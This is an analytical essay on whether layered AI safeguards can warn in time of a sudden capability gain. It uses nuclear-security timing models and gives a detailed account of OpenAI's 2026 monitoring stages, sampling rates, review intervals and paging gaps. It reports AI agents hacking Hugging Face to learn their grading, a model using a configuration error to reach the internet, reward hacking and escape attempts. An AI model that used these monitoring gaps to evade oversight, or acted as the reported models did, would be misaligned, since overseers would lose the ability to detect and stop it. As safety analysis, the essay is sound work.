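# Whether layered AI safeguards give enough warning to stop a sudden gain in capability

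## What the safeguards are asked to do

Companies that build advanced AI models use several methods to keep them safe because each method has known weaknesses. They train a model to behave well, test it in a sandbox (a computing environment cut off from the outside world), use other models to monitor what it does, and search it for hidden aims before they release it. Defense in depth means using several safeguards, called layers, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail.

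The idea of layered safeguards is much older than modern AI, and nuclear engineers worked it out in most detail. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels. The first is careful design and construction, which prevent abnormal operation. The second is control and surveillance systems, which detect faults and bring the plant back to normal. If an accident begins anyway, engineered safety systems protect the reactor core. If those fail, staff try to limit the damage with whatever equipment still works. Finally, off-site measures such as evacuation protect the public from any radioactive material that escapes. Each level is needed when the one before it fails, and the report treats the independence of the levels as a key element of the scheme.

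Most people learn about layered safeguards through the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese, its weaknesses are the holes, and a hazard gets through the stack only when holes in every slice line up. If three layers each miss one dangerous event in ten, and their misses are independent, one event in a thousand gets past all three. The assumption of independence matters a good deal for AI. In the metaphor the holes open and close at random, and *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out that this draws attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. Unlike a worn valve, a capable model with aims of its own might look for the gap in the next barrier.

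AI developers and their advisers have still adopted the idea of layered safeguards because they have nothing better. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no single technique guarantees a high enough level of safety, so achieving very high safety will in practice require several.

### Alignment and the sharp left turn

A model is aligned when it pursues what its developers intend and keeps to the limits they set. Developers can train and test it only in some situations, so they rely on the results carrying over to others, which is called generalization. A model's capabilities can generalize even when its alignment does not. For example, a model that learned to solve one kind of problem might also solve quite different kinds, but stop being honest or letting people switch it off in circumstances unlike any in its training.

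Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, built his best-known warning on that gap. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he guesses that some team's AI will at some point begin to generalize so well, so far outside its training, that it masters fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology and becomes a threat to the entire world more or less by itself. He also guesses that its alignment will prove shallow and fail to generalize along with its capabilities. He calls this the sharp left turn. As an example, he imagines a company that trains its systems to accept removal from video games whenever a designated operator asks. The systems comply, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. When the turn comes, the systems' skills carry over to the wider world, but their willingness to be switched off does not. The scenario does not require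 the AI to rewrite its own code, and Soares notes that humans outstripped every other animal without being able to do that.

If he is right, developers will have designed every layer for weaker systems and tested it on them, and all the layers will have to work against the stronger one at about the same time. Critics of defense in depth conclude that stacking imperfect safeguards does little in the case that matters most.

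### Preventing and revealing

Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the layers are for. A layer can prevent harm, or it can reveal trouble so that people can stop the system. A sandbox with no internet connection prevents harm because a model inside it cannot send anything out. A monitor that reads a session's record after the session has ended can only reveal trouble. Much of the monitoring inside the leading companies works this way. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, who found that Anthropic and OpenAI review the work of their internal coding agents after the fact. OpenAI's monitor covers about 99.9 percent of that traffic, but its review comes roughly half an hour late, so a risk score can arrive after someone has merged the agent's code. A late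 score is still useful, provided the agent did nothing in that half hour that people cannot undo.

Some layers both warn people and stop the model. OpenAI built a monitor for its long-running models that follows an entire session and can halt the session and alert the user.

A safeguard that only detects a problem must be connected to something that acts on it. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* observes that barriers which detect or delay an intruder at a nuclear site have to be tied to a response. OpenAI recently built detection and response as separate systems. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how a monitor that finds a problem sends a stop request to a central service called Control Room, which then blocks any further model output to the job. OpenAI also halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the security alert is false,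 according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Nuclear practice is a useful guide to how much safeguards can rely on detection. The IAEA group put prevention first because it considered preventive measures generally more effective and more predictable than anything done once a plant has left its normal state. It could still give detection and repair a large role because, in most reactor accidents, a substantial time passes between the event that starts the accident and the point where core damage becomes unavoidable, so staff can work out what is wrong and restore what has failed. For events such as the sudden failure of the reactor pressure vessel, where independent levels of defense were not feasible, the group did not rely on operators to notice the problem in time. It asked for extra precautions in advance: better materials, regular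 inspection, careful siting and wider safety margins. Critics of the AI safeguards are in effect arguing that a sudden general gain in capability, like a vessel failure, would leave too little time to respond.

General accounts of AI safety tend to present the layers as prevention. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes layering as a way for other safeguards to prevent a harmful event when one fails. Developers claim more. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a stack of model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring that runs from research through internal use to release. If one layer fails, the company wrote, others help prevent harm, limit its consequences, or "alert us so we can intervene". In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had likewise said that testing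 before deployment must be combined with monitored use and the ability to "intervene, pause, or roll back".

The claim that safeguards will alert people to a failure is in one way easier to satisfy than the claim that they will prevent one. It could hold even if every preventive layer failed, as long as another layer revealed the failure and people stopped the system before the damage became irreversible. But it also requires that the failure produce detectable signs and that people have time to act on them, and neither condition depends on how strong the barriers are.

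### The reply and the objection

In *Putting up Bumpers*, Anthropic safety researcher Sam Bowman argues that developers who fail to solve alignment may still be able to catch a misaligned model and fix it. He argues that a developer with half a dozen good and largely independent ways of looking for misalignment could expect at least one of them to catch any misaligned model of roughly human-expert ability. Applied to a sudden gain in capability, the argument requires that one layer show early enough that something is wrong and that people then stop, not that the layers withstand the stronger system.

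Bowman expects his main assumptions to start to fail once systems are substantially better than humans at reasoning. He admits that estimating when developers have reached that point is not trivial, but he thinks ordinary capability tests, adversarial exercises and warning signs from earlier models will supply substantial evidence. His reply therefore depends on developers being able to tell that systems are approaching the dangerous level before they reach it.

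Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute where Soares works, deny that anyone can count on early warning. "Superintelligences don't give warning shots," they write in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. (A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human.) They argue that danger does not grow in proportion to ability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. It may do nothing unmistakably alarming while it is still weak enough to be harmless, and by the time an escape attempt works, it is too late to respond. The full objection combines this argument with the sharp left turn. It holds that a fast and general gain in capability gives no earlier sign that anyone could act on, and then leaves no time to act.

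The two critics list many warning signs in AI systems, including models that cheated on coding problems and models that tried to escape their servers in laboratory settings, and they complain that people have mostly ignored these signs. Soares wrote in 2022 that people had already seen most of the evidence he expected to give advance warning. He conceded that this was an inconvenient feature of his view, since it means that today's sceptics are liable to stay sceptical until it is too late. Bowman and his critics can agree that today's models have behaved oddly, but they disagree about whether the next sign will be different enough from earlier ones to make somebody stop.

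### Signs, shots and pauses

A warning sign is any observation that should raise the estimated chance of serious misalignment or dangerous ability, whether or not anyone has been harmed. It can be a test result, a line in the reasoning a model writes out, or a pattern in its internal activity. For instance, when Anthropic tested partly trained versions of its model Claude 3.7, it found signs of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what the task was for, and it adjusted the training. Warning signs are often ambiguous. Bowman's rule is that a sign warrants a reaction if it leads well-informed experts to think the model is less well aligned than expected, or to see a non-negligible chance that it is severely misaligned.

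A warning shot is a real incident, short of catastrophe, that shows the danger openly. The closest example so far came in the summer of 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how they were being graded. Experts disagreed about what even this incident showed. According to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, AI safety researchers largely saw a crisis for alignment, while cybersecurity practitioners largely saw a company that had neglected basic precautions.

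A developer that waits for warning shots accepts some real damage in order to learn, while one that acts on warning signs will sometimes stop when there is no danger. The line about superintelligences concerns only warning shots, so by itself it leaves open whether a careful search of a model would have found a warning sign before the model had done anything in the world.

Either is supposed to trigger a pause, which means stopping the training, testing or use of a model until stated conditions are met. OpenAI paused work at more than one of these stages in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code. In September it suspended the training of its most capable models because one had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access; training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet,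 the Russian news site The Insider reported. Earlier in the year, it had paused internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, after staff found it behaving in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. Staff got limited access back only after OpenAI had written new tests and added safeguards. Once a model is on the market, a pause means withdrawing it from customers, and Raj notes that OpenAI already has systems for doing this.

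Of these, only a pause in training stops a model from becoming more capable. Withdrawing a finished model from staff or customers limits what that model can do, but its successor may continue training. *Sharp Left Turn*, Multicore's reference entry on the term for the Alignment Forum, describes the turn as happening while an AI trains. If so, a developer that can withdraw a product within minutes but would not notice a change halfway through a training run has its safeguard at the wrong stage.

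Anyone who has to judge a developer's safeguards by this standard therefore has several questions to answer, roughly in this order:

1. What would it take for a warning to count as having come in time?
2. What can each layer reveal, and about which kinds of trouble?
3. How often would all the layers miss the same thing?
4. Would a sudden, general gain in capability show any sign beforehand?
5. If it did, how long would people have before stopping the system no longer helped?
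6. How quickly did developers notice and stop the incidents of 2026?
7. Which observations count as an alarm, and who is then obliged to stop?
8. What does a pause achieve once it has begun?

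## Setting the test for a warning that comes in time

A warning comes in time if people can recognise it and stop the system before stopping no longer helps. Three stretches of time decide whether they can. The lead time runs from the first detectable sign to the point of no return, which is the last moment at which stopping the system still prevents the catastrophe. The detection delay runs from that first sign until someone, or some system, recognises it. The response time runs from recognition until the system has stopped. The condition is:

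lead time > detection delay + response time

Suppose a model in training gives its first detectable sign at noon on Monday, and the point of no return falls at eight on Tuesday morning. The lead time is 20 hours. If a monitor flags the sign, an engineer confirms it by six that evening, and the run stops at eight that evening, the detection delay is six hours and the response time is two, which leaves 12 hours to spare. But if the engineers check the monitor's flags only once a day, at noon, they see Monday's flag at noon on Tuesday, four hours too late, even though the model and the monitor are the same.

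It can be too late to prevent harm well before anyone sees it. For instance, once a model has copied itself to computers that its developer does not control, switching off the original may not stop the copy.

The lead time also depends partly on the developer, because a sign is detectable only if some layer could pick it up. A better method for examining a model's internal activity might reveal trouble days earlier than its behaviour would, which would lengthen the lead time without slowing the danger. A stronger barrier also lengthens the lead time, by delaying the point of no return.

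Many checks run at intervals, and the interval counts towards the detection delay. If a developer tests a model every two weeks, a sign that appears just after one test can go undetected for almost two weeks. The developer can be sure of a timely warning only if the interval, the time to analyse the results and the response time add up to less than the lead time. A discontinuity, meaning a gain so abrupt that no check falls between the safe level and the dangerous one, violates this condition however good the test is.

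### Guards, barriers and late alarms

Engineers who protect nuclear sites have reasoned this way for decades. Bennett, who worked at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, described a method for estimating whether guards can respond in time to interrupt an intruder in *EASI* (1977), short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. An analyst enters how long each task on the intruder's path takes, the chance that a sensor detects it, and how long the guards need. The method then calculates the chance that the guards hear of the attack "when there is sufficient time remaining" for them to respond, in the words of *EASI Model*, an appendix to a standard textbook.

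Purvis (2013) interviewed Mary Lynn Garcia, who wrote the textbook and spent much of her career at Sandia, for *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed*, and she applied the same rule to ordinary shops. If the police take 20 minutes to arrive, the shop needs to delay a burglar for more than 20 minutes. A shop that cannot do that can still empty the till at night. An AI developer that cannot meet the timing condition can similarly keep a model away from whatever would make it dangerous, instead of relying on an alarm.

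The critical detection point, as security engineers call it, is the last point on a path where an alarm still leaves enough time to stop the intruder. They find it by working backwards from the end of the path. In an example from Oak Ridge National Laboratory's training module *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, the guards need 100 seconds to respond. The thief's last three tasks, from leaving the building to getting over the fence, take 50 seconds in total, so an alarm at the door is too late. The task before those, freeing the material from its tie-downs, takes 60 seconds and brings the total to 110. The alarm therefore has to sound within ten seconds of the thief starting on the tie-downs. A later alarm may help the police investigate, but it will not stop the theft.

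Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011), a classroom exercise, puts numbers on what a late alarm costs. The imaginary intruder needs 320 seconds in all and the guards need 146 on average. The sensors are certain to notice the intruder by the final task. Even so, the guards have only a 54 percent chance of interrupting the attack, because the most reliable sensors stand so near the target that most of the intruder's time has gone by when they sound. At the critical detection point the intruder has 164 seconds of work left, which beats the average response by only 18 seconds, and the guards' time has a standard deviation of 44. They lose many of those races. (The same will be true of any AI developer whose average times only just satisfy the condition.)

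Students then change the site. Cutting the guards' time to 90 seconds raises the chance of interruption to 88 percent. Adding two minutes of delay at the target raises it to 99 percent and moves the critical detection point closer to the target, so a reliable sensor that had sounded too late now sounds in time. Adding one more sensor on the inner fence leaves the figure at 99 percent. The exercise shows how much a site can gain from time alone. It does not show that extra sensors are useless in general, because there was hardly any room left for improvement when this one was added.

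*Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) describes three measures of a protection system: the minimum time an intruder needs, the cumulative chance of detection, and timely detection. Sandia's imaginary site would look safe on either of the first two, since the intruder needs more than twice as long as the guards and is sure to set off a sensor eventually. A developer that reports only how long its sandbox held out against testers, or only what share of misconduct its monitors catch, also leaves out how much time remained when the alarm sounded.

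Critics of layered AI safeguards expect every barrier to give way once a model is capable enough. The IAEA's guidance on the physical protection of nuclear material likewise accepts that an intruder can eventually defeat any barrier, and adds that only the delay after the first detection helps the response. Sandia National Laboratories (2024) put this more bluntly in training slides: "There is no delay without detection".

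A barrier that will eventually fail gives people time to respond only if an alarm sounds while it is still holding. Suppose a model needs a day to break out of a sandbox. If a monitor catches the first attempt, the people outside have a day to respond. If they learn of the attempt only when the model reaches the internet, the sandbox has given them no time to respond, and one twice as strong would only have delayed the escape.

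Someone also has to judge whether an alarm is genuine. In the IAEA's scheme, detection starts with a sensor and is complete only when staff have confirmed the alarm, so the probability of detection is the probability of sensing multiplied by the probability of assessment. If a monitor flags nine dangerous sessions in ten and staff dismiss half of those alarms, together they detect 45 percent of the dangerous sessions (these figures are also invented). The message must then reach the people who can respond. Adams, Green and colleagues observe in *Between detection and neutralization* that analysts often treat these communications as inconsequential, although both interrupting an attack and defeating it depend on them.

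### Computer networks and diverted plutonium

Winn Schwartau, a computer security writer, applied the same reasoning to networks and called it time-based security. *Time-based security explained* (Schwartau, 1998) presents it as a set of formulas for practitioners. His condition, P > D + R, is that a protection must hold (P) for longer than it takes to detect an attack (D) and then react to it (R). In his example, robbers smash a jewellery shop's window, which gives no protection. The alarm takes one second and the police take two minutes, so the stock is exposed for 121 seconds, and the robbers plan the theft around that time.

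He measures time from the start of the attack, whereas lead time starts at the first detectable sign. These are the same moment when someone smashes a window, but not if an attacker can work for a long while without leaving any trace. Most of the protection time has then passed before there is anything to detect.

Schwartau also had a practical reason for preferring this approach to strengthening protection. He thought protection could not be measured, whereas an organisation can time detection and reaction and make them faster. AI developers can similarly plant a fake sign of misconduct, measure how long the monitor and staff take to recognise it, and time the shutdown. The other side of the inequality is much harder to measure because it concerns a model they may not have built yet. A developer could therefore know that noticing and stopping a dangerous model would take 40 minutes without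 knowing whether that is fast enough.

International nuclear safeguards are the closest example of layers that need only reveal trouble, since the inspectors do not guard a country's plutonium. The IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the template for agreements with countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, gives their aim as "timely detection" if a country diverts a significant quantity of nuclear material from peaceful use, and deterrence through the risk of early detection.

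Whether a nuclear safeguards warning comes in time depends on how fast someone could turn the nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA calls this the conversion time and uses it to set its detection requirements. For plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, it is seven to ten days. For the same materials in used reactor fuel, it is one to three months, and for low-enriched uranium, three to twelve months. These estimates are deliberately pessimistic, assuming that the country already has every plant it needs, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. Estimates of lead time for an AI system should be similarly pessimistic, because a developer that assumes a clumsy or unprepared model will think it has longer than it does.

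The IAEA also distinguishes between abrupt diversion, in which a country takes a significant quantity of material all at once, and protracted diversion, in which it builds up that amount gradually. Inspectors can find signs of protracted diversion by comparing what came in with what went out over a whole accounting period. They make interim inspections to catch abrupt diversion, because the material could already be in a weapon by the end of the period. A developer that checks its models thoroughly, but only at the end of training, is prepared only for a slow gain in capability.

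The nuclear scheme still has a gap because it doesn't set aside time for a response. The IAEA defines detection time as the time available for detecting a step, for example from the diversion until the end of the path to weapon material. An inspectorate that raised the alarm on the last day would leave other governments almost no time to respond beyond what it takes to transport the material and assemble the device, which conversion time excludes. The purpose of a warning about AI is to stop the system, so the test must include response time from the start.

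### The chance of a usable warning

The timing condition applies once there is a sign and someone acts on it, and neither is guaranteed. In Oak Ridge's module, detection, assessment, engagement and neutralization form a chain in which every step has to succeed. An AI warning similarly requires that a sign exists, someone sees it, someone acts on it, and the action comes in time. The chance of a usable warning is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each calculated on the assumption that the previous steps have happened.

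The figures below are invented, and serve only to show how the multiplication behaves when capability rises gradually and when it jumps.

| | Gradual change | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|
| A sign exists beforehand | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Someone sees it | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Someone acts on it | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The action is in time | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Usable warning | about 0.40 | 0.007 |

Even in the gradual case, where no single number looks alarming, the developer has only about a 0.40 chance of getting a usable warning. The quickest way to improve this is to make staff more willing to act. If they acted on every sign they saw, the chance would rise to about 0.58. A gradual change may also give people more than one opportunity. Three independent opportunities, each with a chance of about 0.40, would give a combined chance of about 0.79.

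The same remedies hardly help in the abrupt case. Even with perfect monitoring and staff who always act, the chance of success is only 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. Raising the chance of acting in time from 0.1 to 0.8, with nothing else changed, lifts the chance of success from 0.007 to 0.056, because in four cases out of five there is no sign to act on. The developer needs both an earlier sign and more time. If gradual and abrupt change are equally likely, the overall chance of success is about 0.2, nearly all of it from the gradual case. The average can therefore hide almost complete failure in the abrupt case, which is the one critics worry about.

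The last row before the total is the timing condition, including its uncertainty. Nobody will know the lead time exactly, and detection and response vary between occasions, so a developer can only estimate how often the inequality holds. EASI makes this kind of estimate for guards and intruders.

### An intruder who grows stronger

All of these comparisons are imperfect, most seriously because a guard force does not face an intruder who grows stronger during the alarm. Security analysts define the intruder's capabilities in advance. The IAEA's performance-based evaluations check a site against the capabilities written into a threat statement, and testers time each barrier against a particular set of tools. Once the alarm sounds, the remaining delay falls by one second every second, but it could fall much faster with a model that is still training.

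If a model's speed doubles every two hours, a barrier that would take ten hours to break at its initial speed lasts only about 4.3 hours. (The doubling time illustrates the arithmetic and is not an estimate of how fast capability moves.) The work done after t hours, measured in hours at the initial speed, is (2 / ln 2) × (2^(t/2) − 1). A barrier twice as strong would last about 6.0 hours, only an hour and forty minutes longer. A developer that had tested the first barrier against an earlier model and recorded ten hours would expect more than twice as much time as it had.

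The test also depends on how the intruder responds to the guards. Oak Ridge's evaluators typically score only detection and assessment for a nonviolent insider, because such a person will stop when confronted. A model that lets people switch it off is like that insider, so safeguards against it mainly need to recognise the problem. In the sharp left turn scenario, however, the model gains capability but its willingness to be switched off does not carry over. Political pressure cannot make up for this, because governments can apply it to an AI company but not to its model. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* points out that timely warning as it applies to states does not transfer directly to terrorist groups, who are immune to such pressure.

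The IAEA also counts eight kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, and it can estimate from known industrial processes how long it would take to convert that material for a weapon. An AI developer has to guess both how much capability is dangerous and how long a model with that capability would need to cause harm.

Guards can assess an alarm before they respond because an intruder at the fence will be no more capable a minute later. But if a model may be gaining ability while its developer investigates, it is safer to halt the training run first and assess the alarm afterwards. OpenAI's rule that a flagged process stops unless staff can clear it within 30 minutes is a step towards this. Halting first means more interruptions for false alarms, but a halted run can resume.

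## Listing the layers and what each can reveal

Layers differ in how much warning they give. A capability test can raise concern weeks before a model does anything wrong, while a network log can do so only once the model has tried to connect to something. The warning depends on what sign the layer detects, whether that sign appears before, during or after the dangerous act, and how often a person or program checks for it.

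A sandbox delays a model but gives no warning, so people can use the delay only if another layer is monitoring the model. OpenAI now trains its frontier models inside three barriers: sandboxes that restrict what the model may do, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying computer, and network perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of the company's strongest models continually try to break out. These exercises show whether the barriers hold against today's models, but the monitors have to detect real attempts. Control Room acts only on a stop request, so it gives no warning either.

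### Signs before a model acts

Forecasts from smaller models can give the earliest sign of a sudden gain in capability. A developer trains a small model and examines its abilities and behaviour before committing to the large run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes this arrangement for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The company kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to test the model's behaviour and the safeguards around it. Developers make this kind of forecast once for each increase in scale. It leaves them plenty of time to respond if the large model resembles the small one, but none if the dangerous ability first appears in the large run.

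Capability tests measure what a model can do, whatever its aims. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties these tests to two thresholds in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold could open new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development too. The tests gave an early sign on 7 August 2026, when an unreleased model called Astra did so well that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

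The framework had mature tests only for those three areas. OpenAI was still developing tests for a separate group that covered long-range autonomy, self-replication, deliberate underperformance and undermining safeguards. A model in a sharp left turn would probably gain in all of these. It would probably also get better at hacking, so the existing tests might still detect the change if somebody ran them during training and the model did not underperform on purpose.

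An alignment audit examines what a model is inclined to do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) distinguishes fixed tests from adversarial auditing. Fixed tests check, for example, whether an agent bypasses restrictions, acts without permission or hides obstacles from the user. They are good for comparing generations of models, but RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes that they cover only known risks and that models can recognise the patterns of a test. In adversarial auditing, AI agents search for misconduct that the fixed tests miss. Their findings depend on the agents' access and resources, and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use. Both methods assess the model only as it is at the time of the audit.

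Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, gives auditors evidence that does not depend on how the model behaves. Sam Bowman of Anthropic points to a trial in which such methods, along with prompts that took the model out of its usual assistant role, revealed facts about its alignment that ordinary behavioural tests did not readily show. He concedes that something is lost in translating a model's complicated internals into a concept such as a goal. Interpretability work is usually part of an audit, so it happens only as often as audits do.

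### Signs during and after the act

Chain-of-thought monitoring can detect an intention before the model acts on it, since many models write out a plan and then follow it. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the monitor OpenAI ran on its internal coding agents in March 2026 had access to the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The warning comes in time to prevent an action only if the monitor reads the plan before the model carries it out.

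This layer also depends on models continuing to reason in writing. If developers lower a model's reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to hide the misconduct rather than stop. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Design changes can also weaken the layer if they let models do more thinking per written word, because a monitor then has less to read. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change at OpenAI that lets models think for longer before they produce each token, or fragment of text, of their reasoning.

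Classifiers on internal activity avoid some of this difficulty. They are small detectors that run on the model's internal signals while it works, so they do not need the model to write anything revealing. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built classifiers that detect it in real time (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026). These classifiers are the fastest layer, but one built to recognise reward hacking may not respond to a form of misconduct that nobody has seen before.

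Security logs record events on the machines, such as logins and network connections, so a model cannot hide its actions from them just by writing innocent-looking reasoning. A failed attempt to get through a barrier may appear in the logs while the barrier still holds, but a successful connection to the outside world appears only after the model has escaped. Logging is continuous, so the detection delay depends on how soon a person or program reads the entries.

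Monitoring after release finds failures that no one thought to test for. OpenAI researchers had reasoning models study how users reacted in conversations, and found that the models could identify misbehaviour even when users had not realised anything was wrong. This method works well for faults that recur in thousands of conversations and do a little damage each time, but poorly for a fault that does its harm in a single occurrence.

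### The bumpers proposal

Bowman's essay of April 2025 is the fullest plan for combining such detectors. It takes its name from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The intended systems are early ones, with the abilities of a human expert in at least some important fields, and the plan has seven steps:

1. Start with a model that has been through pretraining, the first and most general phase of training.
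2. Fine-tune it to be helpful, harmless and honest, using today's methods.
3. Audit it at several points along the way with many methods at once. These audits are the primary bumpers.
4. If a warning sign appears, quickly find its approximate cause.
5. Rewind the fine-tuning as far as necessary and try again with what the investigation taught.
6. Repeat until the model seems, as far as anyone can tell, to be well aligned. If the attempts keep failing in the same way, change plans and explain why alignment looks intractable.
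7. Release the model gradually, inside and outside the company, and keep monitoring it. This monitoring provides the secondary bumpers, and a substantial warning sign sends the developer back to step four.

In easy cases the repair in step five might mean redesigning one reward or removing a batch of badly labelled data.

The plan rests on the hypothesis that the loop is fairly likely to converge, after a reasonably small number of rounds, on a model that no longer sets off any warning, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. The second claim is harder to support, because a model could also stop setting off warnings by becoming good at avoiding them. Bowman accepts that every round of retraining selects slightly for models that avoid warnings in this way.

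His answer is the number and variety of the bumpers. He trusts no single method, but expects about half a dozen to suffice if each gets the resources of a serious production effort. To slip past them all, a model would have to act harmfully without its internal activity or its written reasoning ever hinting at the intention, even while testers manipulated its inputs and internal states. It would also have to tell real opportunities from the many artificial ones, with humans spot-checking its work. (How far the methods share blind spots is a separate matter, and the half-dozen figure depends on it.)

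As evidence, Bowman wrote that there had been essentially no naturally occurring case of misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly could not have caught. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since nobody would know about a case that every method missed. The long-running model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff in 2026 also complicates the record, because it had faults that the company's existing tests missed. Bowman could reply that those tests were not the full suite he recommends and that step seven worked as intended, but the primary bumpers OpenAI had in place still did not stop the model from reaching staff.

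One of his supporting conditions has also weakened. He assumed that, if trends in model design continued, a model would have to evade detection with little more unwritten reasoning than models could do in 2025. The change that lets OpenAI's models think for longer before each written token goes directly against this assumption.

Bowman proposes to test the bumpers by having researchers who know all of them build a misaligned model on purpose and try to get it through. The bumpers are inadequate if the researchers succeed, but he counts a failure as only indirect evidence of safety, because so many kinds of misaligned model are possible. He also lists findings that should make a developer doubt the whole suite, such as a model whose internal activity shows it working out how to evade several behavioural tests, or one that misbehaves in a staged trap even though inspecting its internals reveals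 no sign of harm.

Both parts of the hypothesis may fail above his ceiling, for systems well beyond human experts. Existing methods may no longer align such a system, so the loop may never end. If it does end, the system may have found a way round the bumpers that no human tester would have thought of. He hopes that by the time systems reach that level, developers will have trustworthy AI researchers of roughly human level to help with the next generation of safeguards. For that to happen, capability must stay near the human level long enough for developers to use them. In a sharp left turn, a model could start a training run below his ceiling and finish above it, and clean audits from the start of the run would then be weak evidence that the model is aligned.

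### How OpenAI's multistage monitor works

OpenAI announced a working system of connected detectors in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. According to the announcement, classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible trouble to automated investigators, with each stage more sophisticated and using more computing power than the last. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can quickly clear it.

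The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it covers (inference is the computation a model does to produce output). The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI did not state what share of its total computing it monitors, so the company-wide increase can't be calculated from this figure. If the monitored work made up half of OpenAI's inference compute, for instance, monitoring would add about 10 percent to the total.

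The system had four stages by 29 October 2026, when OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. Classifiers come first, tuned to catch as much as possible even though this causes false alarms. An AI reviewer then examines the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs the events and can run code in an isolated environment to check the evidence. For sensitive work, a final stage compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation before deciding whether to alert a person. This comparison might expose a misleading transcript that got past the reviewer.

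According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI is still evaluating whether its classifiers detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5 percent of the activity they let through. If the classifiers miss some kind of misconduct completely, and each instance has an independent 5 percent chance of selection, the chance that at least one of n instances reaches the reviewer is 1 − 0.95^n. That chance passes 50 percent at 14 instances and 90 percent at 45. Random sampling will therefore eventually pick up repeated misconduct, but it has a 95 percent chance of missing a single decisive act.

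The most important change since August affects frontier reinforcement learning runs and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which matter most for a sudden gain. Both now skip the classifiers and go straight to the AI reviewer, a change NDTV Profit attributes to the sensitivity of the classifiers. The reviewer runs after every turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. It probably assesses each case better than the classifiers did, but less often, so an agent that works for two hours before either event can go unreviewed for that long. OpenAI says it is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

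How quickly an alert reaches staff depends on the kind of work being monitored. Where paging is switched on, high-priority alerts typically reach them within 15 minutes. But Diario TI reports that false alarms are too frequent for round-the-clock paging everywhere, so staff are paged at night only for frontier training. For other work they are paged in office hours, except for internal Codex traffic, where paging is off. If office hours run from nine to five on weekdays, an alert about an evaluation at seven on a Friday evening could wait 62 hours for a human, unless it is one of the critical alerts that pause the work automatically. OpenAI published no detection rates with its account of the system, so an outsider can estimate how long an alert takes to reach staff much better than how often a problem will trigger one.

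### Different layers at different phases

OpenAI's reliance on each of the four layers it described in November changes over a model's life. During research, the company is least sure of a model's alignment, so it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. It also measures how reliably monitors can detect misconduct from a model's reasoning and actions, which gives some warning if chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less effective. A model has to pass a safety review before it enters the next phase.

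Once employees use a model for practical work, it may have access to the internet and the company's messages and code. At that point, OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. After release to outside customers, alignment and system-level controls remain important, but monitoring has less reach. The monitor for outside use of the most cyber-capable models does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff. It can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. The monitor also has less context when customers have arranged for OpenAI to keep none of their data.

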